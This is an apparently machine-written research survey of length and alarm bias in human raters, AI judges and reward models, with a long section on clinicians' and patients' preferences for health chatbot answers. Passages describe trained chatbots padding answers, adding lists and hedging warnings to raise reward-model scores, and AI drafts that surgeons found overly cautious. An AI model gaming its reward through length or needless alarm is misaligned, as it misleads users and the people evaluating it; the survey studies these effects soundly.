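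Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to compare answers, which could add a separate length bias. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 pairs of conversations that people had already judged. The people tended to prefer the longer conversation. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer one, but often still picked the longer one when they had chosen the shorter. The study's measure of this bias, which is zero if a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5.

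Watts and colleagues found the opposite in Indian languages, where people favoured length slightly more than GPT-4 did, so an AI judge is not always more biased than the people it replaces. GPT-4's bias showed in Saito's experiment when people preferred the shorter answer, and such cases are useful for testing reward models too. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and at least as heavily formatted as the one they chose.

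### Pairs that differ only in length

Longer answers may score higher because they are better, so testing whether length alone affects the choice requires two answers that differ only in length. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to make such pairs. To test length, they had GPT-4o answer a question, then told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else. Rewriting can alter the phrasing in other ways, so they also had GPT-4o rewrite the long version into a short one, and compared the two rewrites instead of comparing the long version with the original answer.

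They built pairs in the same way for list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 human-judged pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online raters judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because those questions needed expert knowledge.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the 89 pairs with a clear verdict, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. The human figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so even the top of that range is below half. The gap was similar for jargon, which people chose 20.9% of the time and reward models 47.5%. But people and reward models chose lists about equally often, and reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did.

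The average correlations given earlier, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, measure how closely a difference in a feature, such as the number of extra tokens, is related to which answer wins. To find the source of this gap, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, such features occur together with others. An expert's answer may be both more accurate and more technical, so a reward model can come to reward the jargon. In the rewritten pairs, the jargon appears without the expertise, and people reject it while the reward model still scores it favourably.

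Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as amplifying artefacts in the data, but "amplifying" may not be quite the right word for length. Amplification makes a small preference larger, whereas here people and reward models had opposite preferences. People's preference about length was much the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, so the reward models can't simply have exaggerated it. They may have learned to favour longer answers because length was associated with something else.

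The experiment has limits. All four reward models learned from the same dataset, so they may share its quirks. The longer rewrites can also add information, not just words. In the paper's example, a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them on new examples. They had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the rejected answer in existing comparisons, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs should learn that length or jargon doesn't by itself make an answer better. For length, they used 1,000 pairs.

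After this training, the reward models chose the longer version about 15 percentage points less often, which brought them closer to the rate at which people chose it. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But the rate at which they disagreed with people about individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so it isn't clear that they got better at predicting which long answers people would reject. Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by about 23 points, and jargon, by about 17. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, but those increases could be due to chance.

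### How a small edge grows

A length term in the Bradley–Terry formula shows how a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\Delta q + \beta\,\Delta \ell)$$

Here Δq is how much better A is than B, Δℓ is how much longer it is, and β is the weight that raters give to length. (In the earlier training formula, β stood for the strength of optimisation.) If the two answers are equally good and βΔℓ = 0.3, the longer one wins σ(0.3), or 57%, of the time. The same bonus can cancel a difference in quality, so a shorter answer that is better by 0.3 wins only half the time, instead of the 57% it would win if raters gave length no weight.

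The figure of 0.3 is realistic. In the French votes, one standard deviation of length is worth about 0.08 on this scale overall and 0.37 among short answers.

A reward model that learns these preferences perfectly will score each answer as its quality plus the bonus for length. Human raters are inconsistent, so in 100 comparisons between equally good answers they choose the longer one about 57 times, but the reward model scores the longer one higher every time. Any method that keeps the highest-scoring answer will therefore always choose the longer of two equally good answers.

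One such method is best-of-*n* selection, in which a chatbot writes *n* answers to a question and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a chatbot's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the score. Suppose also that quality varies independently of length and adds to the score with a standard deviation of 1. If both length and quality follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will average about 350 words, and the highest-scoring of 64 about 367.

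The effect is larger when the candidates are similar in quality. If the standard deviation of quality is only 0.3, the best of 16 averages about 425 words. A capable chatbot's answers to an easy question may well be this similar, in which case length will often decide which one wins. If the developer then trains the chatbot on the winning answers and samples again, the next round starts from a higher average length.

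This growth happens in real training runs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but training doubled the length of the model's summaries. In a separate experiment on helpful conversation, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training, roughly half of the model's answers were. Since people hadn't chosen lists more often in that data, the reward models must have come to score lists higher for some other reason.

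Eisenstein and colleagues hoped to prevent such errors by combining the scores of five reward models, expecting each to make different mistakes. This improved the results overall, but answers still grew longer and used more lists, because all five models had the same bias.

Optimisation can also make answers shorter. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with the source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

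Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from training came from length. They grouped answers of similar length and checked how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained a second chatbot without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. A panel of raters simulated with OpenAI's models then compared each trained chatbot with the original. Their third dataset, RLCD, consists of conversations with preferences generated by a language model.

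| Dataset | Average length before and after normal training | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The share was lower on Stack Exchange, possibly in part because the original answers were already close to the length cap.

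The win rates are harder to interpret because the simulated raters may favour length themselves, though they didn't simply pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time, while the chatbot trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained chatbot from rambling, so it reached the target length by being more descriptive. If so, even a crude reward for length can produce some useful detail.

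These experiments used small models from 2023. Developers have since tried to remove the bias and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models favour concise wrong answers over correct ones.

### Do longer answers win because they contain more?

Longer answers usually contain more information, and it would be odd to call a preference for more informative answers a bias. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and tends to grow with length. If they are right, raters prefer longer answers mainly because those answers contain more information.

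In one study, GPT-4 answered 805 questions normally, concisely and in detail. People then compared the concise and detailed answers with the normal ones, which averaged about 364 words. The concise answers won only 10.81% of the time, and the detailed ones 61.61%. The 25 judges worked in technology or research and knew language models well, so their taste for detail may not be typical.

In two tests with GPT-4 as the judge, padded answers won less than half of their comparisons with the original. One repeated the same text three times, and the other was filled with broad, unrelated details. Because GPT-4 often favours longer answers, this is fairly strong evidence that length alone isn't enough to win.

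Hu and colleagues also had people compare answers with others in the same range of length. The concise answers' win rate rose from 10.81% to 29.56%, and the detailed answers' fell from 61.61% to 56.02%. Both rates moved about halfway to 50%. The remaining gaps could reflect differences in quality, but length could still have played a part because the matching was loose. The shortest range ran from 0 to 200 words, and the comparison answers in it averaged 146, so a concise answer of 50 words would still have been compared with a much longer one.

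The results fit well with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. People chose padded versions of an answer about a third of the time and more detailed answers about 62% of the time, so they seem to like content and dislike padding. Reward models gave longer answers higher scores in both experiments. All ten that Hu and colleagues tested scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. The evidence for a true length bias is therefore stronger for reward models than for people.

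But more information doesn't always make an answer more useful. Hu and colleagues estimate information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical measure that rises as a text becomes more varied and less predictable, whether or not the reader needs the information. A paragraph on aneurysms would add to the information mass of an answer about mild headaches without being repetitive or off-topic. A rater who likes thorough answers could prefer the version with that paragraph, even if it gave the reader a worse idea of the risk.

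A longer answer can have more information mass but lower information density, meaning less information per word. Answers averaging 913 words had about 26% more information mass than answers averaging 146 words, although they were more than six times as long. GPT-4 still preferred longer answers, up to a point. Against the normal answers, answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time, those averaging 708 words won 71%, and those averaging 913 words won 67%. A judge comparing two answers can skim them and reward the total amount of information, but a frightened user has to read the whole answer to find out what to do.

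### Thumbs ratings

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparisons between two answers. Users of ordinary chatbots mostly give thumbs ratings, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how length affects these ratings on any major chatbot. The companies that run the chatbots hold most of the data, and Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) note in *compar:IA* that outsiders generally can't access it. The French site publishes users' reactions to individual messages, but the dataset that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed didn't include them, so they estimated the effect of length only on votes.

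The available figures show that people rarely rate chatbot answers. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how the speed of an answer affects people's judgements, users reacted to only 3.5% of 11,699 chatbot answers, giving 2.17% a thumbs-up and 1.32% a thumbs-down. Users of an in-house coding assistant described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) rated about 0.6% of turns. Because users choose when to rate and do so rarely, the ratings could be heavily skewed.

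Thumbs ratings can also depend on things other than the text. In *Worth the Wait?*, stored answers that appeared all at once got fewer thumbs-up and more thumbs-down than newly generated answers that appeared gradually.

A preference for longer answers in side-by-side comparisons may not carry over to thumbs ratings. A rater who sees two answers can notice that one covers a disease the other leaves out. Someone who sees only a short, calm answer about headaches has nothing longer to compare it with and may be satisfied. The closest public evidence is Meta's finding that a model trained on thumbs-up clicks scored wordy replies above clarifying questions. But length may not explain that result, because the wordy replies also gave the user an answer instead of asking for more information.

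## Do clinicians and patients prefer longer health answers?

Clinicians who compare two health answers tend to choose the longer one, especially when the other is only a sentence or two. But clinicians write short answers themselves, and when they edit a chatbot's draft they mostly shorten it. Researchers have tested patients less often, and the few results suggest that patients find doctors' messages too short and chatbots' slightly too long.

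### What clinicians choose

The most detailed evidence on clinicians comes from *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians judge chatbot answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between two answers, without knowing which model wrote each one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations), with −1 or −2 counted as a failure. The researchers could therefore check whether clinicians preferred the safer answers.

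The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. Long answers also failed on harmlessness 49.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Together, these results suggest that clinicians prefer longer answers even though those answers are more dangerous.

These results are weak evidence that length itself is linked to danger, because complicated cases invite long answers and are also easier to get wrong. In the same data, answers to long case descriptions failed on harmlessness 36.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for answers to short ones. To isolate the role of length, the researchers would have to compare longer and shorter answers to the same case.

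The two failure rates also conflict with the rest of the paper. Its table of results by model gives harmlessness failure rates of 5.0% to 18.0%. The rate for all answers has to lie in that range, so the rates for short and long answers can't both be above 18.0%. The table leaves out one of the 13 models, but a single model is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Perhaps the length analysis used a different set of ratings. Something similar seems to have happened with escalation, meaning advice to seek more urgent care, which appears in 1.1% to 1.4% of answers when the paper groups them by case length and in 5.1% to 7.5% when it groups them by answer length. Until the researchers explain these differences, the 49.7% figure is best left out of any argument about length.

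For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 choices from clinicians who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots. The answers clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for those they rejected. The effect of length was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for formatting and for which chatbot wrote the answer, and Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't meaningfully affect how clinicians judge quality.

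Their estimate is about the same size as the one from the French voting site, though. One standard deviation of extra length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 53%, compared with 52% in the French data. With so few votes, the plausible range is 48% to 58%, which neither confirms nor rules out a small preference for length. Bold text had a clearer positive effect, and lists had a slight negative one.

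Clinicians explained 153 of these choices. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician complained that an answer was unwieldy and asked for something brief, such as "cardiac causes (unlikely if asymptomatic)". That wording includes the danger but reassures patients without symptoms that it is unlikely.

Most of the questions in both studies came from clinical work. The votes show what clinicians like to read, which may differ from what they would want their patients to read. For example, a neurologist looking for a diagnosis may want a list of every rare cause of headache, but may not want a worried 30-year-old to read it.

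### Do clinicians choose the less safe answer?

The title *Preferred, Not Safer* suggests that they do. The paper's best test of this uses the 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, in which both answers had complete scores. For harmlessness, the clinician gave the chosen answer a lower score than the rejected one in 4.0% of these comparisons, and an equal or lower score in 46.0%.

The 46.0% sounds damning, but most of it consists of ties. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the full picture:

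| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When a clinician gave the two answers different scores for harmlessness, they chose the safer one 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Ties are common on a five-point scale because two safe answers can easily both get +1 or +2, and the clinician then has to choose on other grounds. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher than the other on any of the four criteria.

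These results may make clinicians look more careful than they are. The same clinician chose the answer and scored its safety, so one who liked an answer for its polish might also have rated it safer than it was. Safety scores from a second clinician who hadn't seen the first one's choice would be a much better test.

Elhassan and colleagues then tried to work out what drives the choices. They predicted each choice from three groups of features:

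- safety scores, for accuracy and harmlessness;
- surface features, which are length, clarity and completeness;
- cautious behaviour, meaning that the answer refused to help or advised escalation.

The paper uses McFadden's pseudo-R² to measure how well each group of features predicts choices. It is 0 when the features are no better than guessing and 1 when they predict every choice with certainty. The value was 0.588 for surface features, 0.551 for safety scores and 0.0002 for cautious behaviour. The paper reports these as 51.6%, 48.3% and 0.1% of their sum, respectively.

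The small lead for surface features means little, because completeness and clarity are the clinicians' own ratings and both can be part of real quality. An answer that leaves out the warning signs of meningitis, for example, is both incomplete and unsafe. Length is the only one of the three surface features that a computer could count, and the paper doesn't report how well length alone predicts choices.

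Surface features and safety scores also overlap heavily in what they predict. With all the features together, the pseudo-R² is 0.731, far less than 1.139, the sum of the two groups' separate figures. Surface features add 0.180 to what safety scores predict, and safety scores add 0.143 to what surface features predict. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could be attributed to either group. So the data can't show whether clinicians chose an answer because it was safe or because it was thorough, and in most cases it was probably both.

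The result for cautious behaviour is only weak evidence that clinicians neither reward nor punish alarm. Few answers in the data refused or advised escalation, and a rare feature can't explain much of the variation in 5,168 choices, even if it strongly affects the choice when it occurs. The researchers also used simple text rules to detect cautious behaviour, and such rules can detect "go to the emergency department" more easily than a frightening paragraph about aneurysms.

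### Are the most popular models the least safe?

The paper's second argument compares each model's popularity, measured by a Bradley–Terry score, with its failure rate. The most popular model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, more than any other model. The paper contrasts this in its conclusion with a "more conservative" model that failed in 7.2%.

But that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the second most popular, and the third most popular, DeepSeek-Chat, had the lowest failure rate, at 5.0%. Llama 3.3 failed in only 6.8% of ratings but was second to last in popularity, while GPT-4o, the least popular, failed in 15.7%. The text also describes some of the most preferred models as having negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is the accuracy score of QwenVL Max, the ninth most popular model.

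The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between popularity and the harmlessness failure rate. If popularity here means the Bradley–Terry scores, more popular models fail less often, which is the opposite of the paper's message. But the numbers in its table give a correlation of about −0.06, which is close to zero. That would support the milder claim that a model's popularity with clinicians is a poor predictor of its safety.

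Even the milder claim is shaky, because the models answered different cases. Some had to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 89.9% of answers about these failed on accuracy or harmlessness, while none of the 41 answers about general surgery did. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on the cases it received, as the researchers warn.

Among short answers, a model's popularity correlated with its accuracy score at 0.62, but among long answers the correlation was 0.01. Clinicians may be good at recognising accurate models when the answers are short enough to check, and worse when they have to skim. With only about a dozen models, the difference could also be due to chance.

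### Letting safety scores overrule the vote

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. They count a clinician's vote for answer A as a win for answer B if the clinician scored B higher for harmlessness or accuracy. They then recalculate the Bradley–Terry scores from the corrected votes. Several models that are more cautious move up, and some that are persuasive but weaker move down.

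The rule is simple but crude. Suppose a clinician prefers answer A, which scores +1 for harmlessness and +2 for accuracy, to answer B, which scores +2 for harmlessness and 0 for accuracy. The rule gives the vote to B because it scores one point higher for harmlessness, even though A scores two points higher for accuracy. The rule also doesn't change votes on ties, so length and polish can still decide them. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete scores, the rule would reverse only about 4% to 6% of votes.

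For the headache question, the bigger problem is that the harmlessness score may not penalise needless alarm. An answer that lists the worst possible causes could get full marks, because every hazard it names is real and advice to see a doctor is rarely dangerous, while reassurance that misses a tumour would fail. A ranking built on such scores could therefore favour models that tell everyone to see a doctor. To be useful here, the ranking would need a separate score for whether the answer conveyed how likely the danger was.

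### When the shorter answer came from a doctor

In earlier studies that compared chatbots with physicians, the chatbots' answers were much longer. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which, and they preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of their 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

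Length explains some of this, but apparently not all. The chatbot's share fell to 71.4% when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and to 62.0% against the longest quarter of physicians' answers. Physicians who wrote longer answers may also have taken more care, so length may not account for the whole drop. The evaluators were co-authors of the study, and the physicians' answers were quick replies from volunteers, which don't show how well a physician can write.

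Two examples printed in the paper show that length and alarm are only loosely connected. In both, all three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, which was longer than the physician's but not more frightening. For a person who had swallowed a toothpick, the chatbot's answer was the more reassuring one, and said twice that serious harm was highly unlikely. For a person whose eye had been splashed with bleach, the physician wrote "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye, and gave a number for poison control. The chatbot explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, listed the symptoms that needed urgent attention, and added that blindness was unlikely.

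A third person had hit their head on a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised going to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list but also said it was important to see a professional to rule out a serious injury. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, although on average they rated the physician's higher for quality, 4.67 against 4.33. They rated the chatbot's far higher for empathy, which may explain their preference.

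A fourth person had been coughing for three to four weeks and asked whether it could damage the lungs. The physician suggested a decongestant, said that recovery "just takes time", and mentioned possibly trying an inhaler. The chatbot raised pneumonia and twice recommended seeing a health care provider. This time only one of the three evaluators preferred the chatbot. These few examples can't establish a pattern, but they show health professionals turning down a longer and more worrying answer.

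*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023; not the Singhal who studied reward models) found a similar preference for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 consumer health questions with answers written by other physicians. They favoured Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine measures, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and likelihood of harm. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth, inaccurate or irrelevant content. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters long for Med-PaLM 2 and 337.5 for physicians.

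We would expect that if longer answers are rated higher for leaving less out but lower for including too much. Singhal, Tu and colleagues say length may have helped Med-PaLM 2's ratings. They add that when someone asks whether symptoms are worrying, asking for more information may be better than listing every possible cause.

The advantage was also much clearer in side-by-side comparisons. When physicians scored single answers to the 140 questions, they rated Med-PaLM 2's answers and those written by physicians about equally. The smaller study may have missed a modest difference, but the result also fits the idea that raters favor length more when they compare two answers than when they give one answer a thumbs up or down.

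Evaluators don't always prefer the chatbot's answers. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT 3.5 with the drug information service of a German university hospital on 70 questions from health professionals. All three evaluators, who ranged from a first-year resident to a specialist with 23 years' experience, preferred the service's answers and found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. This is probably because the questions were specific ones about drug interactions and doses, and senior physicians approved every answer from the service.

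*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, found no clear preference between ChatGPT's answers and doctors' answers. Evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete but preferred them in only 48.4% of 1,578 judgements. The doctors' answers averaged 3.95 out of 5 for quality, close to ChatGPT's 3.98 and well above the physicians' average of 3.26 in Ayers's study. Adding more detail seems to help little when an answer already covers what matters.

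### What patients choose

Patients may want different things from an answer than clinicians do. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* measured patients' views on length most directly. Bariatric patients rated the length of answers from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the chatbot's 3.4, so patients found the physicians too brief and the chatbot a little too wordy, though the chatbot was somewhat closer to the ideal. They also rated the chatbot's answers as more complete, 4.5 against 3.4.

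*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* also found higher satisfaction with longer replies. Satisfaction averaged 3.96 for AI replies, which were about 1,470 characters long, and 3.05 for clinicians' replies, which were about 250. Longer replies from clinicians were more satisfying than shorter ones, but length had no clear effect among the AI replies. In the French votes, too, extra length helped short answers much more than long ones. Adding another paragraph to a chatbot answer that already has several would therefore do little to please readers.

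Lay readers respond to more than length. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison, using a large group of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality and empathy. When the researchers coded the answers, they found that the chatbot gave more medical information than the physicians, but also acknowledged the person's feelings more often, praised them more often for seeking help and sounded less hurried. A calm answer to the headache question could acknowledge the person's feelings, praise them for asking and sound unhurried in a sentence or two.

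In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, a survey of 1,455 people, participants slightly preferred messages written by AI, but they were more satisfied when told that their clinician had written the message. More than 75% were satisfied regardless of who wrote the message or who they were told had written it.

The Med-PaLM 2 study is at most weakly relevant to what the public wants. Its six lay raters, all in India, found Med-PaLM 2's answers more helpful and relevant than the earlier Med-PaLM's shorter answers. But the paper reports no lay ratings of the physicians' answers, and Med-PaLM 2 was also better in other ways.

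Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, held length roughly constant and varied the advice. They showed 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore pairs of WhatsApp conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. The two chatbots in each pair asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One followed clinical guidelines and, for example, recommended rest and fluids for the cold. The other over-prescribed, as many Indian doctors do, and offered antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

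The over-prescribing chatbot was preferred in at least two of the three cases by 54% of people, which is too close to half to rule out chance. Among people with a degree, 36% preferred the over-prescriber, compared with 72% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12. Reward models trained separately on these two groups' ratings would learn nearly opposite preferences.

The participants' reasons explain why calm advice can be unpopular. Several felt that a consultation should end in treatment, and one said of the advice to rest, "We can take rest by ourselves." Another thought a chatbot seemed like a scam if it began by saying no medicine was needed. These people wanted something to be done, not a longer or scarier answer. A worst-case answer that recommends a scan might still satisfy them better than reassurance would.

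More people preferred the guideline advice when it came with a short explanation. Raghunath and colleagues showed another 100 people the over-prescribing chatbot and a new one that gave the guideline advice with a sentence or two about the alternative. For the cold, it explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice, and the share who chose the over-prescriber every time fell from 23% to 2%. The explanation made the guideline answer slightly longer, but it added a reason rather than a list of hazards. Some participants still preferred the over-prescriber because it was "short and crisp", like their own doctor.

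The illnesses were hypothetical, and the participants all worked at or belonged to one institution. Someone with a real headache and a prescription in hand might be harder to persuade. Still, the idea is easy to test with the 30-year-old, whose chatbot could explain why a week of mild headaches doesn't call for a scan.

### What doctors do when they write and edit

Doctors' preferences look different when they write or edit answers themselves. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o, and by telling GPT-4o how to revise its draft. Answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, about one sentence, compared with 335 when the surgeons edited the draft directly and 352 when they gave GPT-4o instructions.

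The surgeons left most of the 144 drafts alone. They directly edited 34 (23.6%), and those edits cut the average length from 356 characters to 264. They deleted material 39 times and added content 14 times. Across both kinds of editing, they removed almost every closing line that told the patient to consult a doctor. One surgeon called the AI "overly cautious and ambivalent" and said that patients who ask about swimming should be told firmly not to swim for the first month.

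When these surgeons changed a draft, they usually made it shorter and more definite, but the finished answers were still much longer than the ones they wrote themselves. One reason is that they often didn't bother to edit. A surgeon who would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". An unedited draft therefore doesn't show that the doctor liked its length.

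The surgeons also rated one another's answers without knowing how they had been written. The answers based on drafts were longer than those written from scratch, even though the surgeons had cut the drafts, and the surgeons rated them as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. Some of the short answers were clearly inadequate. One told a patient that complete bed rest wasn't recommended and that they could resume their daily activities, but didn't mention any precautions.

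These behaviours needn't conflict. Every extra sentence takes a doctor time to write, but a doctor rating a reply spends only a few seconds reading it. A doctor editing a draft has a particular patient in mind and may notice a useless sentence that a rater would accept. Of writing, rating and editing, rating is therefore the most likely to favour length.

Clinicians also rewrite AI drafts heavily in everyday practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. It reports that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. It also reports that in real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed edits. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a Dutch study of 919 messages, clinicians started from the AI draft 58% of the time. Only 43% of those replies,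 or about a quarter of all messages sent, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

Clinicians sometimes lengthen drafts when they edit them. The Dutch study includes a two-sentence draft reply to a patient, with advice to wait until the norovirus had cleared, up to three weeks, before sending a stool sample. The clinician wrote a longer reply, sympathising with the patient, recommending a four-week wait for this particular test, and explaining what would happen if the result was high.

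## Do people reward the alarm itself?

To test whether people reward alarm, researchers would need to ask raters to choose between two equally long and accurate answers, one more frightening than the other. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on chatbot answers about health or other areas of risk, such as money, travel or home safety, so all the evidence is indirect.

### The nearest chatbot experiments

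A few studies vary something close to alarm. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), the 384 people who saw structured information about the risks of using AI for health questions trusted the chatbot less than the 116 who didn't, by almost half a standard deviation. They were warned that the chatbot may be wrong, not that they may be ill, so this result is weak evidence about how people respond to worst-case answers.

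*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) varied the urgency, authority and emotional tone of chatbot messages while keeping the task comparable. Authority and emotional framing had the strongest effects on people's behaviour, and some of the change persisted a week later. But the study measured compliance rather than approval, and someone may go to hospital because of a frightening answer and still rate it poorly.

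Outside health, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) collected comments on chatbot advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants complained 71 times that an answer was too long and overwhelming. The paper also suggests that safety warnings may help survivors feel validated in their caution. So people who already suspect danger might like a warning even if they find the answer too long.

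### Warnings as a sign of competence

The closest study design comes from research on rumours. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) investigated why so many rumours are about danger. They suspected that people see someone who mentions a threat as more competent, and tested this with Americans recruited online.

Participants read pairs of short texts, supposedly written by employees, describing a guided trek in the Amazon, a computer program or a recipe for wildebeest stew. The wording varied slightly within each pair, but only one sentence differed in content. One description of the trek warned of leeches that cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Participants chose the more competent author or answered "don't know".

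In a second study, Boyer and Parren replaced the neutral sentence with a negative but non-threatening one, such as "the Amazon is Brazil's poorest region." If bad news alone impressed people, the writer who warned of danger should have lost the advantage.

| Product | Chose the author who warned, over a neutral author | Chose the author who warned, over a negative author |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon trek | 73.0% | 71.3% |
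| Computer program | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Wildebeest stew | 55.9% | 60.5% |

The advantage remained. Boyer and Parren compared these shares with one third because there were three possible responses. But at most about 5% of people answered "don't know", so one half is a fairer benchmark. Compared with one half, the 55.9% for the stew could be due to chance, but the other five results are too high to be due to chance.

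Some of the warnings were also more useful than the sentences they replaced, so people may have been rewarding practical advice as much as danger. In the text about the computer program, the warning was that pressing control keys during installation could damage the hard disk, which a reader can act on. The neutral version said that the program would check the disk's condition, which gives the reader nothing to do. The "threat" in the recipe was only that the meat turns bitter if it simmers too long.

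A third study suggests that a warning may give a text little advantage when the competing text also contains one. Participants read a text with a threatening sentence and another with a negative sentence, then chose between their authors. For a seaside resort and a brand of nappies, people in a pre-test had rated the negative sentence as nearly as dangerous as the threatening one. Participants chose the threatening text's author 42.5% of the time for the resort and 48.8% for the nappies. For a washing machine, where the threatening sentence was clearly more dangerous, 66.9% chose its author.

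This matters for the headache question because the calibrated answer also contains warnings, in its list of signs that call for an ambulance. If people reward any mention of danger, they should reward the calibrated answer too, and only an answer that does nothing but reassure would be at a disadvantage. Boyer and Parren didn't test whether ten warnings make an author seem more competent than three.

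The effect also seems to depend on comparing two texts. In a fourth study, 69 people read a text with a threat and a version without it, rating the usefulness of each from 1 to 7 before reading the other. Among texts read first, those with a threat averaged 5.4 and those without averaged 5.5. Texts with a threat got higher ratings when read second, while those without tended to get lower ones, though that drop could be due to chance. This study asked about usefulness instead of competence, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies.

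If chatbot answers work the same way, alarm, like length, would gain more from pairwise preferences than from thumbs ratings.

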